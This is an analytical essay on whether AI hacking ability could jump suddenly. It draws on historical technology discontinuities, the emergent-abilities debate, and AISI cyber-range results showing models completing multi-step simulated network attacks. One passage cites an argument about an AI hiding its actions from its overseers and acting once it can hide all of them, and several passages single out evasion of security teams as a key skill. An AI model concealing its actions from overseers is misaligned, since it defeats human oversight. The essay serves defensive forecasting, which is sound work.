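*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes an alarm to detect when AI has sped up a company's own research. The alarm goes off if the company's newest model improves on its previous one at no less than five times the normal rate over at least three months. The smallest jump that qualifies is fifteen months of normal progress in three months, which puts the model twelve months ahead of the trend. If a company releases models more often than every three months, the newest model is compared with one from further back. The rule works equally well for fast and slow trends, but because of the three-month minimum, a sudden gain from a single release counts only after it is averaged over the preceding quarter.

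The measure that best fits a defender's problem is probably a comparison with ordinary forecast errors:

$$z = \frac{\log_2 h_{\text{new}} - \log_2 h_{\text{trend}}}{s}$$

Here $h_{\text{new}}$ is the new model's time horizon, $h_{\text{trend}}$ is the horizon the old trend predicted for that date, and $s$ is the typical size of past errors, in doublings. A model that lands 1.5 doublings above the trend is clearly a surprise if the typical error was 0.3 doublings, because it is five times as far off as usual. If the typical error was 0.75, the model is only twice as far off, and a defender should have allowed for something like it.

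Grace made a similar comparison by eye when deciding which jumps were robust. Quantifying it requires enough past forecasts to estimate $s$, and AISI has few. Uncertainty about the slope also adds to the error. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Predictions based on those two values differ by a quarter of a doubling after only six months.

### Jumps and changes of pace

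Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of the 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the link is real, more fast progress may follow a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the YBCO jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The flight speed record was 19 years ahead of trend in 1956, and its growth went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year.

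Grace called this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it, and said the numbers might be a bit off. The method also produces some of the overlap automatically, because the first records after a speed-up still count as jumps.

A defender who has just seen a jump also needs to know how often jumps come with changes of pace. Among the 20 trends with a discontinuity, this happened in at most about 14. The share of individual jumps that came with a change of pace must be lower, since many trends had several jumps and few had several changes of pace. The Great Eastern, for example, was a large jump in ship size that led to no boom in bigger ships.

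Progress in general AI ability has also sped up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI reports a similar speed-up of 90% on its index, and a 40% speed-up from October 2024 in the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

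This change was not much of a jump. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that it only slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose that date because it was the hardest one for their forecast.

Their simulations show how hard it is to recognise a new pace in time. When they simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A defender using such a method after an apparent jump would wait a few months for an answer and could not be very confident in it.

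### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. The ratings are on the Elo scale, which measures strength by results against other players. The largest departure was four years, in 2008. (An earlier AI Impacts page dates it to 2007 and puts it at just over five years.)

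Even this jump was partly due to a change in the test. The Swedish testers moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Rating lists whose hardware hadn't changed also showed a large jump, so the new program was much better, but the Swedish list exaggerated the difference. Comparing AI models with different token budgets can exaggerate a difference in the same way.

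The other case is AlexNet, the neural network that won an annual image-labelling contest in 2012. In the contest's first two years, every team had mislabelled at least 25% of the images. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this was three years ahead of trend when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal. The group considers the error rate itself the least suitable measure, because reducing it from 50% to 49% is easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%.

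Two earlier contests were too few to establish the shape of the trend, so AlexNet could not have been a robust discontinuity on any scale. But the result also shows that a ten-year threshold suits AI badly. AlexNet was several years ahead of a trend that was two years old, which is as large a jump, relative to the length of the trend, as some of the ten historic jumps.

### The case for approximate continuity

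In 2025, safety researchers at Google DeepMind set out the fullest argument against large jumps in AI. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI ability improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort, though not necessarily smoothly over time. If AI begins to do much of the research itself, progress could speed up dramatically within months and still be continuous in their sense, because research effort would have risen just as dramatically.

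If abilities arrive in a roughly predictable order, developers can build safeguards for the next stage without preparing for every possible one. They can tolerate surprises if they are rare, affect only a narrow ability, and don't take a model from complete inability to reliable success in one step.

The historical part of their case relies on AI Impacts, so it is not independent evidence. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* called the base rate for large jumps "extremely low" when the group had verified only about five cases. The group later found many more. The estimate also left out cases where a quantity first rises from zero, which AI Impacts treats as separate and common. That omission is serious for hacking, because the first successful attack of a given kind may be what a defender fears.

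The evidence from AI benchmarks is stronger. David Owen found in 2024 that a model's computing power predicts its average score on a broad set of tasks, with errors of at most 20 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times the computing power in the data. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, using models trained with a twentieth of its computing power. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

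Performance on individual tasks is less orderly, and Owen often could not predict it. The DeepMind researchers searched for cases where a model went from guessing to over 90% correct in one step and found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test designed to trip models up. Each jump followed an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more. The researchers took this as reassurance that dramatic jumps are rare, and argued that the scoring method explains many of the smaller ones.

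The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that specific abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and it is not yet clear whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

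A smooth average may also hide an uneven process. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training added to it. Each can level off, but the combined curve still looks exponential if reasoning training takes over as progress in the base model slows. In this model, the trend continues only while breakthroughs keep arriving. The paper suggests that gains from reasoning might level off soon, though the hacking results of late 2026 show no sign of it.

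So the evidence for continuity is good for averages over many tasks but fairly weak for any single attack task. Zero Energy is an awkward case for the DeepMind argument because, at face value, GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to succeed at it and the two newer OpenAI models succeeded reliably. This may not contradict continuity as the researchers define it, since the newer models could have had far more computing power and research behind them, and the older model might have succeeded with a longer attempt. Neither point would have helped a defender who had planned around the older model's score.

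## What caused past jumps, and whether hacking has the same causes

The causes of several of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' records are fairly clear, and an attentive observer could have seen at least one of those jumps coming. A forecaster who knows nothing about why technologies jump can only use a base rate. The causes often overlap. Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that might explain their jump: a new physical phenomenon, huge spending, late understanding and a mechanism with a threshold.

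### Crossing the Atlantic

Aeroplanes improved for sixteen years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. Ships kept the record until 1919. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, by AI Impacts' figures, and sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record at once. The *Daily Mail* had suspended its prize for the flight during the First World War, which may have made the jump bigger by delaying serious attempts.

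A cyberattack with many stages can produce the same pattern. A model may get steadily better at entering a network, moving between its computers and reaching the target, yet never complete an attack because it is still poor at one stage. Even a model that is likely to succeed at each stage can be unlikely to complete a long attack, because it must succeed at all of them. On AISI's range The Last Ones, for example, models completed many more steps in early 2026 than in 2024, but a count of complete takeovers would have shown much less of that progress.

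The transatlantic telegraph is an even closer match. On one attempt, the cable broke and its end sank after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it, so the company had nothing that could carry a message. When a ship brought an unbroken cable into port in 1866, it seems to have taken less than a day to start sending telegrams.

The analogy is weaker where people can help. An aeroplane needs the full range to cross an ocean, but a criminal can use a model that does only half of an attack and do the rest themselves. AI Impacts makes this point about automation in general, arguing that self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation because drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. For the same reason, the damage from AI-assisted attacks could rise gradually while the number of fully automated attacks jumps.

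AI Impacts also notes an exception, which applies to hacking too. If a computer is fast but can't drive safely, nobody can combine its speed with a human's driving skill. An attack that needs a person at one stage can go no faster than that person, and a criminal group has only so many skilled people. Once a model can do every stage, the group can run as many attacks as it can pay for, so a real jump is most likely in the speed and number of attacks.

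### How to forecast a missile

The intercontinental missile of 1957 also entered the transatlantic record by passing a threshold in range, but in this case a forecaster could have worked out the size of the jump in advance. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engine stops. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest distance it can travel is

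$$R = \frac{v^2}{g},$$

where $v$ is that speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, $v$ has to be about 5 kilometres per second. The missile achieves this range when it climbs at 45 degrees, and its horizontal speed is then about 70% of $v$, or 7,000 knots.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* lists the previous record as 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation airliner in 1945. A ballistic missile had to fly more than twenty times as fast to cross the Atlantic. A missile slower than 2,314 knots would have kept the jump under a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, but it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

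The approximate date was predictable too, as Grace points out, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes. *Historic trends in altitude* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives heights of 85 kilometres for German V-2 rockets in 1942 and 175 kilometres in 1944, and other rockets went higher over the following decade. A forecaster could have predicted a leap at about the time when the trend in rocket speed would reach 5 kilometres per second. Extending the transatlantic record would not have helped, because it contained no rockets until the Soviet R-7 flew in August 1957. The R-7 cut the shortest time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

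A cyber forecaster would likewise track the skills an attack requires, not just the number of completed attacks. These skills include finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits, moving from one computer to the next, evading detection, and recovering from mistakes during a long task. Testers can measure each skill separately by giving a model an attack with the earlier stages already done. If a model is weak at only one of these skills but improving at it, the number of completed attacks will probably jump when that skill catches up with the others.

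Evasion may be the skill holding models back. In Irregular's tests, evasion barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The newer model always succeeded on the Zero Energy range, but that range did not test evasion. If detection is the main thing stopping models on well-defended networks, a modest improvement in evasion could cause a sudden rise in successful attacks there.

The forecast would be much less exact than the one for missiles. No equation gives the level of evasion an attack requires, and that level depends on how good the defenders are. Networks also differ in what makes them hard to attack, so a model should pass their thresholds at different times. The share of all networks that a model can break into will probably rise more smoothly than its score on any one of them.

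### New principles

In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful for its weight as TNT. By 1945, the best was 4,500 times as powerful, as Grace (2015) recounts in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Nuclear weapons release energy from atomic nuclei instead of the chemical energy that older explosives use. Nuclear fuel typically stores about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical fuel, and nothing known lies between the two ranges.

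A new principle doesn't always produce a jump. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) compares the bomb with jet-propelled cars, which could eventually go much faster than cars with ordinary engines. The first jet cars to take the land speed record were only slightly faster than their rivals, and the gap grew over time. Nuclear weapons might also have improved gradually if early versions had been weak, but Grace argues that weak early versions weren't possible because a nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass.

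A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, which had the power of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter answered that the trend concerns power for weight, and by that measure the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. Nobody would have had a reason to start with a weak bomb unless it was easier to make, so Grace's explanation depends only on the weaker claim that there was no easy, low-power version to build first.

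Reasoning models, the obvious counterpart in AI, arrived in September 2024 and behaved more like the jet car. A developer can build a weak reasoning model by training a small one or training for a short time, because there is no equivalent of a critical mass. Ho and colleagues found faster progress after September 2024 but not much of a jump. If other new methods in AI also allow weak early versions, they should usually lead to faster progress from about the same level.

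Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, are probably a better guide than the bomb. From 1911 to 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose slowly from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to just under 30, and the leading theory seemed to rule out anything much higher. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at 35 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this 26 years ahead of the trend, but it was more surprising that a ceramic worked at all. The next year, a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin, which was 140 years ahead of the trend, and a third reached 105 kelvin later that year.

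The 1986 superconductivity result gave about a year's warning to anyone who understood why it was strange. The material superconducted only a few degrees above the supposed temperature limit, but it belonged to an unexpected family of materials, many of which nobody had tested. The equivalent in AI hacking would be a model that does something experts thought its type of system couldn't do, even if its overall score barely changes. A forecaster who looks only at scores would miss this. However, experts are often surprised, and most surprises won't lead to a jump.

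### New algorithms

AI can also discover new principles itself, including faster algorithms. One example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The goal is to determine whether some choice of true or false for every variable meets all the conditions.

A mathematical breakthrough on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, may not make hacking easier. Some tools for finding vulnerabilities turn questions about a program into puzzles of this kind, and the search for a secret encryption key can be written as one too. But theoretical results often concern how solving time grows as puzzles become extremely large, and a method that is faster on those may be too slow at the sizes that matter in practice.

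Suppose a new method solves any puzzle with $n$ variables in about $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps. For large enough puzzles, it beats every method whose time grows exponentially with $n$. Guessing a 128-bit key takes up to $2^{128}$ tries, which is already far too many. If finding the key takes 10,000 variables to write as a 3-SAT puzzle, the new method needs about $2^{750}$ steps, so it is vastly slower than guessing. The puzzles that come from checking real programs are usually much easier than the worst case, and existing software already solves many of them quickly, so a better worst-case guarantee may not help there either.

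A theoretical advance of this kind is therefore evidence of faster attacks only if it leads to a program that beats existing solvers on the problems that come up in security work.

A practical method for breaking a widely used cipher would be much more serious, since every system that relied on it would become vulnerable at about the same time. Cryptographers usually break weakened versions of a cipher before the full one, which gives some warning, but AI could make that warning much shorter.

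### Concentrated spending

The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. About 90% of the money went to factories and producing the nuclear material. Grace thinks that physics, rather than this spending, determined the size of the jump. If people had spent a little on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, they would still have gone straight from having no nuclear bombs to having very powerful ones.

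Spending probably did determine when the first atomic bomb was built. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of enriching uranium in parallel, which accounted for around half of its cost, and other countries later built their weapons for much less. Grace suggests that the United States paid extra for speed because it was at war.

Nuclear weapons may not have brought a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that early nuclear weapons cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough and probably understates the cost of conventional bombs, because it leaves out everything but the explosive.

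In AI, developers can increase ability by spending more money, without first having to cross a physical threshold. A company that trains a model with ten times the usual computing power should expect a better model, and researchers can predict its average performance fairly well from smaller models. A jump in spending could therefore cause a jump in hacking ability without any new idea. Outsiders could forecast the jump if they knew about the spending, but a company can keep a large training run secret until it releases the model.

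Money alone can put a model only so far ahead. When the largest AI projects cost around $100 million, a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much. At the rate computing power was then growing, that would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead. AI Impacts would not count a jump of that size, but on AISI's cyber trend four years is about ten doublings of the time horizon. As budgets have grown, it has become much harder to afford ten thousand times the budget of the largest projects, so a jump from secret spending should now be smaller.

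An attacker can also get better results without training anything, by raising the token budget for each task, as AISI found on its cyber ranges. The Manhattan Project needed years to build its factories, but anyone with access to a model and enough money can raise a token budget in an afternoon. Testers can prepare for this by measuring performance at several budgets and extrapolating to estimate roughly what a richer attacker could do with the same model.

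### Metrics that nobody was trying to improve

In 1918, Germany shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with the Paris Gun, which sent its shells 42 kilometres up. That altitude was 227 years ahead of the trend, but the gun used no new principle and took little time to develop. According to Porter's *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), the technical manager of the arms maker Krupp proposed it in late 1916, and the army approved it on condition that it be ready for production within 14 months. To save time, the designers started from surplus naval guns.

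The Paris Gun was a poor weapon by ordinary standards. Its shells were small, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city. The Germans wanted long range so they could frighten Parisians, and the altitude the shells reached was a by-product of that range. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build one.

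Transatlantic crossing times fit the same explanation. From 1841 to 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and AI Impacts found only one ten-year jump in that period. Later, when crossing times seem to have mattered less, aircraft were about 20 years ahead of trend four times between 1938 and 1974. In 1979, a type of airliner that dated from 1965 set a record for subsonic flight, so someone could probably have set it much earlier. AI Impacts calls this weak support for the idea that neglected metrics jump more, since the change from ships to aircraft happened at the same time and could also explain the jumps.

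### Does effort make progress smooth?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, have argued that metrics tend to improve smoothly when many people are working hard to improve them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees. They were debating AI at least as powerful as humans, but most of the steps in their arguments also apply to hacking.

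Christiano starts from the observation that valuable improvements attract people and money. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives a reason to doubt that this always happens in time. A few years before the first nuclear weapons, even physicists generally thought them impossible, so nobody could have considered the investment and rejected it. Other critics point to start-ups that beat large companies despite the enormous rewards available to both. A defender can reply that the start-up worked in a small, neglected field, but then the prediction depends on how one defines the field.

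The next step in the argument is that many researchers will find the easy improvements early, leaving only ones that take a lot of work and add a little each. Yudkowsky answers that a small technical improvement can still have a huge effect. In his view, the Go program AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also gives the example of an AI that hides its actions from the people who run it. If it can hide only 95% of them, it will expect to be caught and won't act, but if it can hide all of them, it can go ahead. The same reasoning applies to an intruder hiding from a security team, which is another reason to watch closely how well AI can evade detection.

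Christiano also expects new approaches to start out worse than the ones they replace. Observers can then track a new approach as it improves and estimate when it will overtake the old one, much as a forecaster could have done with rockets. But he grants that a private project can work unseen for a while, so that what its staff see as steady progress looks like a jump to everyone else. This exception could be important for hacking, since AI companies often test models internally before release.

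The intercontinental missile looks like a counterexample to the argument, because the United States and the Soviet Union badly wanted to be able to strike each other, and delivery speed jumped anyway. A defender can reply that the R-7's range was only about double that of a Second World War bomber, so range, which both countries needed, improved much more smoothly than speed. This is a fair reply, but the jump in speed still mattered because it cut warning time from hours to minutes.

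The two sides are closer on narrow abilities than they seem. Shah accepts that anyone who knows of a critical threshold should predict a jump there, though he thinks such thresholds are rare and doubts that AI in general has one. He also expects some specific abilities to appear abruptly, as arithmetic did in language models. A forecaster could therefore agree with Shah about AI as a whole and still expect jumps on particular attack tasks.

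AI Impacts adds an economic version of the argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would not, because the better guns would also be much more expensive. This argument is less convincing for hacking, because attackers don't bear most of the development cost. AI companies pay to make models better at programming and other work, and an attacker who gets access pays only to run them.

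How well the smoothness argument applies to AI hacking depends on how hard people were trying to improve AI hacking before 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, encouraged work in this area through contests for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities automatically, with finals in 2016 and 2025. But AI companies had much stronger commercial reasons to improve their models' programming than their hacking, and they rarely disclose how much training goes into any one skill, so outsiders can only guess how much effort went into each.

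Vulnerability discovery and exploit development depend heavily on reading and writing code, so they probably benefited from the work on improving models' programming. Few paying customers need a model to evade a security team or stay hidden in a network for days, so those skills may have received much less attention. If Christiano and Shah are right, jumps are more likely in these skills than in those closest to programming.

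The evidence so far only partly fits this. Before Mythos Preview, AISI's cyber time horizon had grown quite steadily, which suggests that a by-product of heavily funded work can improve smoothly too. But the clearest advance Epoch AI found in Mythos Preview was in exploit development, one of the skills closest to programming.

Hacking has received far more attention since April 2026, including through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders access to Mythos Preview. By Christiano's reasoning, this attention should eventually make progress smoother. In the short run it could make progress less smooth, because people who start working on a neglected skill may find many of the easy improvements at once.

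## How the choice of metric creates or hides a jump

The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was a huge jump in speed for short messages but no improvement for long ones. A fast steamship took about nine days to cross, however many words it carried. The cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, or about six words an hour. Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, if they were already written down.

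AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* bases its figure of 2,085 years ahead of trend on a 140-character message, a length chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". At the rate of the Queen's message, 700 words would have arrived only about twice as fast by telegraph as by ship. The length at which the two would have been equally fast is uncertain. According to Conversable Economist's *When information flows became fast* (2018), President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. At that faster rate, the ship would have been faster only for messages above about 3,200 words.

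On another metric, the jump disappears. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) follows the product of bandwidth and distance, roughly how much information a technology can send and how far. The group found no jump of more than ten years in it between 1840 and 2015. (The page has some uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts doubts would change this conclusion.)

All of these metrics are valid. The cable was a large jump for a merchant who wanted the price of cotton in Liverpool, because the message needed only a few words, but a newspaper that wanted the full text of a long speech still had to wait for the ship. The size of the jump depends on what someone wanted to send, and a forecaster of AI hacking likewise has to decide whose needs the metric should reflect.

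### Why narrow metrics may jump more often

In AI Impacts' records, the 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. For jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, the averages were 2 and 0.3.

A narrow metric may show more jumps because it leaves out the technologies that would have filled the gap. AI Impacts expected transatlantic message speed to be jumpy because the metric excludes anything that works only on land or over short distances, such as the semaphore, a chain of signalling towers within sight of each other. Averaging may also make broader metrics smoother. Grace's intuition is that the top speed of Volkswagens should be jumpier than the top speed of all cars, because one company's leap often only brings it level with a rival.

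Grace wasn't sure this intuition holds. When rockets overtook other ways of reaching high altitude, the record for rockets alone could have been rising smoothly while the broader record suddenly began rising faster. Selection may also explain some of the difference, because people may notice a jump in the size of ships more easily than one in a scientific measurement. Features are easier to measure too, so jumps in them are easier to find.

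A forecaster should therefore expect more jumps in the success rate on one kind of exploit than in an index that combines many cyber benchmarks, but comparing 4.6 with 0.7 is a poor guide to how many more.

### When every step has to succeed

Scoring can turn steady improvement into something that looks like a jump, and attacks with many steps are especially prone to this. Suppose an attack has $n$ steps and a model succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

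$$P = p^n.$$

If the attack ends at the first failed step, the average number of steps completed is

$$E = p + p^2 + \dots + p^n = \frac{p\,(1 - p^n)}{1 - p}.$$

For 32 steps, the two scores behave very differently:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

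When the success rate per step rises from 90% to 98%, the average number of steps completed rises less than threefold, while the chance of completing the whole attack rises about fifteenfold. An evaluator who gave each model ten attempts and counted only complete attacks would probably record no successes for the weaker model and about five for the stronger one.

In the same calculation, if a model that succeeds at 90% of steps can retry each failed step once, and the retry is just as likely to work, its success rate per step rises to 99%. Its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 72% without any change in the model. This is one way a bigger token budget could produce an apparent jump.

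The steps of a real attack aren't independent or equally hard. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time at 31 of 32 steps and 10% of the time at the last, its average rate per step is about 97%, and the formula predicts that it will complete 39% of attacks. The true figure is just under 10%, because no attack can succeed without the hard step. The formula can also predict too low a rate. Suppose that in half of its attempts a model finds an approach that is certain to work at every step, and in the other half it has a 90% chance of success at each step. The average is 95%, for which the formula gives 19%, but the model completes about 52% of its attacks.

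### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step range has this structure. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential attack. The table combines results from AISI's original paper, its later posts, and CAISI (2026). CAISI is AISI's US government counterpart, and the two tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
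|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | not reported | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | not reported | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 million | 11 | not reported |
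| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

CAISI did not name the models in the last row. The count for GPT-5.5 comes from AISI, but Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of Mythos Preview written about four weeks after its announcement, gives 2 of 10.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. The rise from no completions to three was the most striking result, but it is rather weak evidence of a jump in ability. If two equally good models make ten attempts each and complete three attacks between them, one model will have completed all three about a fifth of the time. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is even weaker evidence, since a gap of at least three completions would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

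The average number of steps is more informative because failed attempts also count toward it. It rose from 16 to 22, an increase of 38%. Comparing Mythos Preview with the older 10 million token result for Opus 4.6 would have shown the average more than doubling. The real improvement was substantial, but most of that apparent doubling would have come from the larger token budget.

We can test the simple chain by comparing the two scores. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so it should have completed 22% of its attacks, but it completed none. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and should have completed 46%, but it completed 30%. Kimi K3 should have completed about 25% but completed 10%, and the best US models also fell somewhat short of the 80% that their average implies. With ten attempts per model, any one of these gaps could easily be chance. But they are all in the same direction, which suggests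 that models tend to get stuck at particular hard steps, probably late in the chain.

Estimates of how long the steps would take a human expert fit this explanation. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI estimated that the first 22 steps of the best run would have taken an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. The last ten steps would take about 8 hours, or three times as long per step. Going from 22 steps to 32 is therefore more progress than going from 12 to 22, although both add ten to the step count. Measuring progress in human hours would correct for this, but those estimates are uncertain too. AISI's later posts put the whole range at 20 hours instead of 14.

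Models can also get stuck for different reasons. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from this result whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task organised. The difference matters for forecasting because a model that lacks one particular skill may advance many steps at once after gaining that skill.

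### Did Opus 4.6 almost finish?

Point Estimate argues that the first complete attack did not imply a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 of 32 in the best of its ten attempts. If so, a gain of four steps changed the all-or-nothing score from failure to success.

The figure of 28 is plausible but unconfirmed. In AISI's paper, the best single run by any of the seven models it covers, including Opus 4.6, reached 22 steps. The two numbers may come from different sets of runs. AISI's April comparison used ten full-budget runs of Opus 4.6 and plotted the range from worst to best, so Point Estimate may have read the 28 from that chart.

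On the simple chain, a model that averages 16 steps would reach step 28 in about a quarter of its attempts, so a best run of 28 would not be unusual. That supports Point Estimate's view that completions were already close. However, a model's best run out of ten is partly luck, and the best run tends to improve the more often testers run the model. If the last few steps are the hardest, reaching step 28 once also doesn't mean that a model is nearly able to finish. Point Estimate gives a good reason not to treat the first completion as a jump in itself, but its argument can't show that no jump happened.

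### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In the original paper, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete the range either. A few weeks later, the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that big changes in ability don't always need a new model release.

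Mythos Preview's earlier score of zero on Cooling Tower gave forecasters almost no evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the range that simulates ordinary office computing. Once a model can get past the office network, its score may rise suddenly because it can finally use skills it already had.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about a similar problem in language models for several years. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend in the smaller models' results. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues found the same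 pattern in dozens of tasks.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A multi-digit arithmetic answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so steady improvement on each digit produces the same steep curve as the 32-step attack. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly right answers, its arithmetic improved smoothly. With larger test sets, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero were sometimes right. Over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities they examined in BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

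Wei answered that an exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 needs 38 and has no use for 37, even though it is closer than 2. The 2022 paper had already looked at a smoother measure, the probability that models gave to correct answers, and found that it improved while accuracy was still at chance level. But this improvement did not show at what model size accuracy would rise sharply.

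Later work supported parts of both positions. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on several tasks stayed at chance until a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring, so changing the metric doesn't remove every threshold. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from model scale and found that simple trends fitted well in only 39% of cases.

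Rosie Zhao and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2025, after training small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, they found that the runs split into successes and failures, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, but any single series of models could appear to jump. Developers can rarely afford to train a frontier model more than once, so outsiders see only one of the possible results.

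### An attacker needs the whole chain

Schaeffer and colleagues' work suggests that a smoother score may explain a jump on an all-or-nothing test, but that doesn't make the jump's consequences any smaller. If an attacker wants a company's research data, a model that stops after 28 of 32 steps has not obtained it. For that attacker, the complete attack is the natural unit, and a rise from 3% to 52% is a real change in how useful the model is.

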